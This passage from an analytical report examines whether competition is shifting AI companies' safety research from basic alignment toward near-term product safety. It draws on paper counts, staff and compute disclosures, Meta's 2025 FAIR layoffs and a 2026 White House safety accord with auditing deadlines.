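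Shah and Farquhar also describe a change in the mix of work that would not have shown up in a count of papers. The team used to prefer conceptual approaches that might work for superintelligence. It avoided the alignment problems of current Gemini models because they took much effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. It now works closely with the Gemini teams and concentrates more on "landing things in production". One reason is that current models may resemble those that will soon speed up AI research. Another is that this acceleration could happen quickly, in which case the next few Gemini models are the ones researchers need to align.

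This is a clear shift towards near-term safety work, and it extends well beyond the interpretability team. Like that team, the researchers attribute the shift to technical reasons and forecasts rather than pressure from managers. Some basic research has continued, including a proof that any generally competent agent must have learned a model of its world. But a count of publications would not distinguish that proof from a study of how one stage of training affects Gemini's safety, since each is one paper.

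An invented company shows how far selective publication can mislead. The number of papers is:

papers = staff × projects finished per person × share of projects published

Suppose each person finishes half a project a year. In the second year, competition leads the company to hire mainly for near-term work and publish less.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic alignment researchers | 20 | 24 |
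| Near-term safety staff | 20 | 60 |
| Basic projects finished | 10 | 12 |
| Near-term projects finished | 10 | 30 |
| Share of basic projects published | 90% | 75% |
| Share of near-term projects published | 60% | 10% |
| Basic papers | 9 | 9 |
| Near-term papers | 6 | 3 |
| All papers | 15 | 12 |

The number of papers falls by a fifth, although the staff more than doubles, from 40 to 84. Basic research rises from 60% to 75% of the papers, while basic researchers fall from half of the staff to 29%. The company has expanded both basic and near-term research and favoured near-term work, but an outsider who counted only papers would conclude that it had cut its safety research and protected the basic part.

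Paper counts can also overstate safety work. A company that wants to look responsible might publish a larger share of its safety work while doing less of it, particularly if the papers reveal nothing useful to rivals.

### Staff, money and computing power

Staff figures would avoid most of these problems. The Future of Life Institute requested almost exactly the figures needed when it surveyed companies, asking each to list its technical safety teams, say whether they worked on immediate product safety or on forward-looking, fundamental research, and give the number of technical staff in each. Only Z.ai gave a number, listing a team of ten or more that works on immediate product safety. OpenAI named eight areas of work, from interpretability to tests for dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic and Meta named teams, but none of the three gave sizes.

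Spending is just as unclear. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, committed in March 2026 to invest at least $1 billion within a year, with "AI resilience" as a core area. The money will cover independent testing, industry standards and foundational safety research, along with unrelated causes such as curing diseases, but the Foundation has not said how much each will get. Google DeepMind has a fund of $5 million to $15 million a year for outside safety researchers. Its priorities include interpretability and scalable oversight, so it probably supports some basic alignment research, though the fund is tiny for a company of Google's size.

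Computing power is the resource that basic researchers and product teams are most likely to compete for. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reports that at least 73% of one leading AI company's computing expenses in its 2026 accounts were for purposes other than serving paying customers. That share would include the training of new models as well as any safety work. Gan also quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool", which it can direct to research, model development, customers or internal use. A manager can therefore move processors from an alignment project to a product without buying or selling anything, and the accounts would look much the same.

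Gan's model of how a company should divide this pool assumes that safety research gets 5%, which is not an estimate of any company's actual share. In the model's main scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so safety research would end a year with more than twice as much computing power even if its share fell from 5% to 3%.

Companies have also become less open about such matters. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the average score on an index of what AI developers disclose rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Computing resources were among the areas where they disclosed least. Even if companies disclosed the totals in full, safety research would still be hard to distinguish from capabilities research, and basic alignment research would be even harder to separate from other safety research.

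### Meta's research laboratory

Competition might reduce all basic AI research, not only alignment research. Meta is a useful comparison because it had a laboratory mainly for fundamental research, FAIR, which Yann LeCun founded in 2013.

In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, at FAIR and in its product and infrastructure teams. Meta was not short of money, having promised to invest $72 billion in AI that year (Fortune, 2025). Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, told staff that a smaller team would need "fewer conversations" to make a decision. SiliconANGLE's *Meta lays off 600 AI workers to streamline its Superintelligence Labs unit* (2025) reports that Meta spared only one of the division's four teams, the new TBD Lab, which works on its large language models.

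Research & Development World reports that just under 3,000 people remained, so about one in six had lost their jobs. It also repeats a CNBC report that FAIR and the product teams had been competing for computing resources. This supports the idea that a rich company can still crowd out basic research.

But Meta cut its product teams too, so the cuts were not a simple move from basic to applied work. Without figures for each team, we can't tell whether FAIR lost a larger share of its people than the others did. More clearly, Meta put its most important models ahead of everything else. OpenAI did something similar two months later, when it prioritized ChatGPT over its image and video generators.

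LeCun announced in November 2025 that he would leave to start a company and continue his research on AI that understands the physical world. Some of the research his employer lost moved elsewhere, as happened when alignment researchers went from OpenAI to Anthropic. The growth in conference papers also suggests that AI research as a whole has not shrunk, although those papers include much applied work and come from universities as well as companies.

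FAIR's experience is weak evidence about alignment specifically, because Meta had never done much safety research and so had little to crowd out. The Future of Life Institute counted only five safety papers from Meta in 2024, one in 2025 and three in the first five months of 2026.

### The White House deadline

Governments can also change the mix of safety research. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with President Donald Trump. The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models by 31 December, and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Companies face no penalty for missing the date.

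The companies also promised to publish by the end of the year a plan for technical safety controls in areas such as cyber security and biosecurity, and to have minimum internal controls in place by the end of January, according to CFi.CN's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026). Reviews by company boards are also due in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

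All of this is near-term safety work. An auditor needs a current model to examine and a standard to compare it with, and a general theory of how networks represent goals provides neither. A company can meet the December deadline by renaming an existing team, hiring new people or reassigning researchers. Four weeks is too short to hire many specialists, so any company that lacks a suitable team will have to staff one mostly with existing employees.

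That won't necessarily reduce basic alignment research much. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already employ people who test and monitor models, and can probably comply by reorganising them. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February, is more likely to need a new team, because the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. But xAI had published no safety papers either, so it probably has few basic alignment researchers to reassign. The larger effect may come later, if auditing firms recruit from the small group of people who might otherwise do basic research.

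Rules can also favour basic research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* cites proposals in many countries that would require companies to explain important decisions made by AI. Current methods often can't provide reliable explanations, so a strict requirement would give companies a commercial reason to fund more basic interpretability research.
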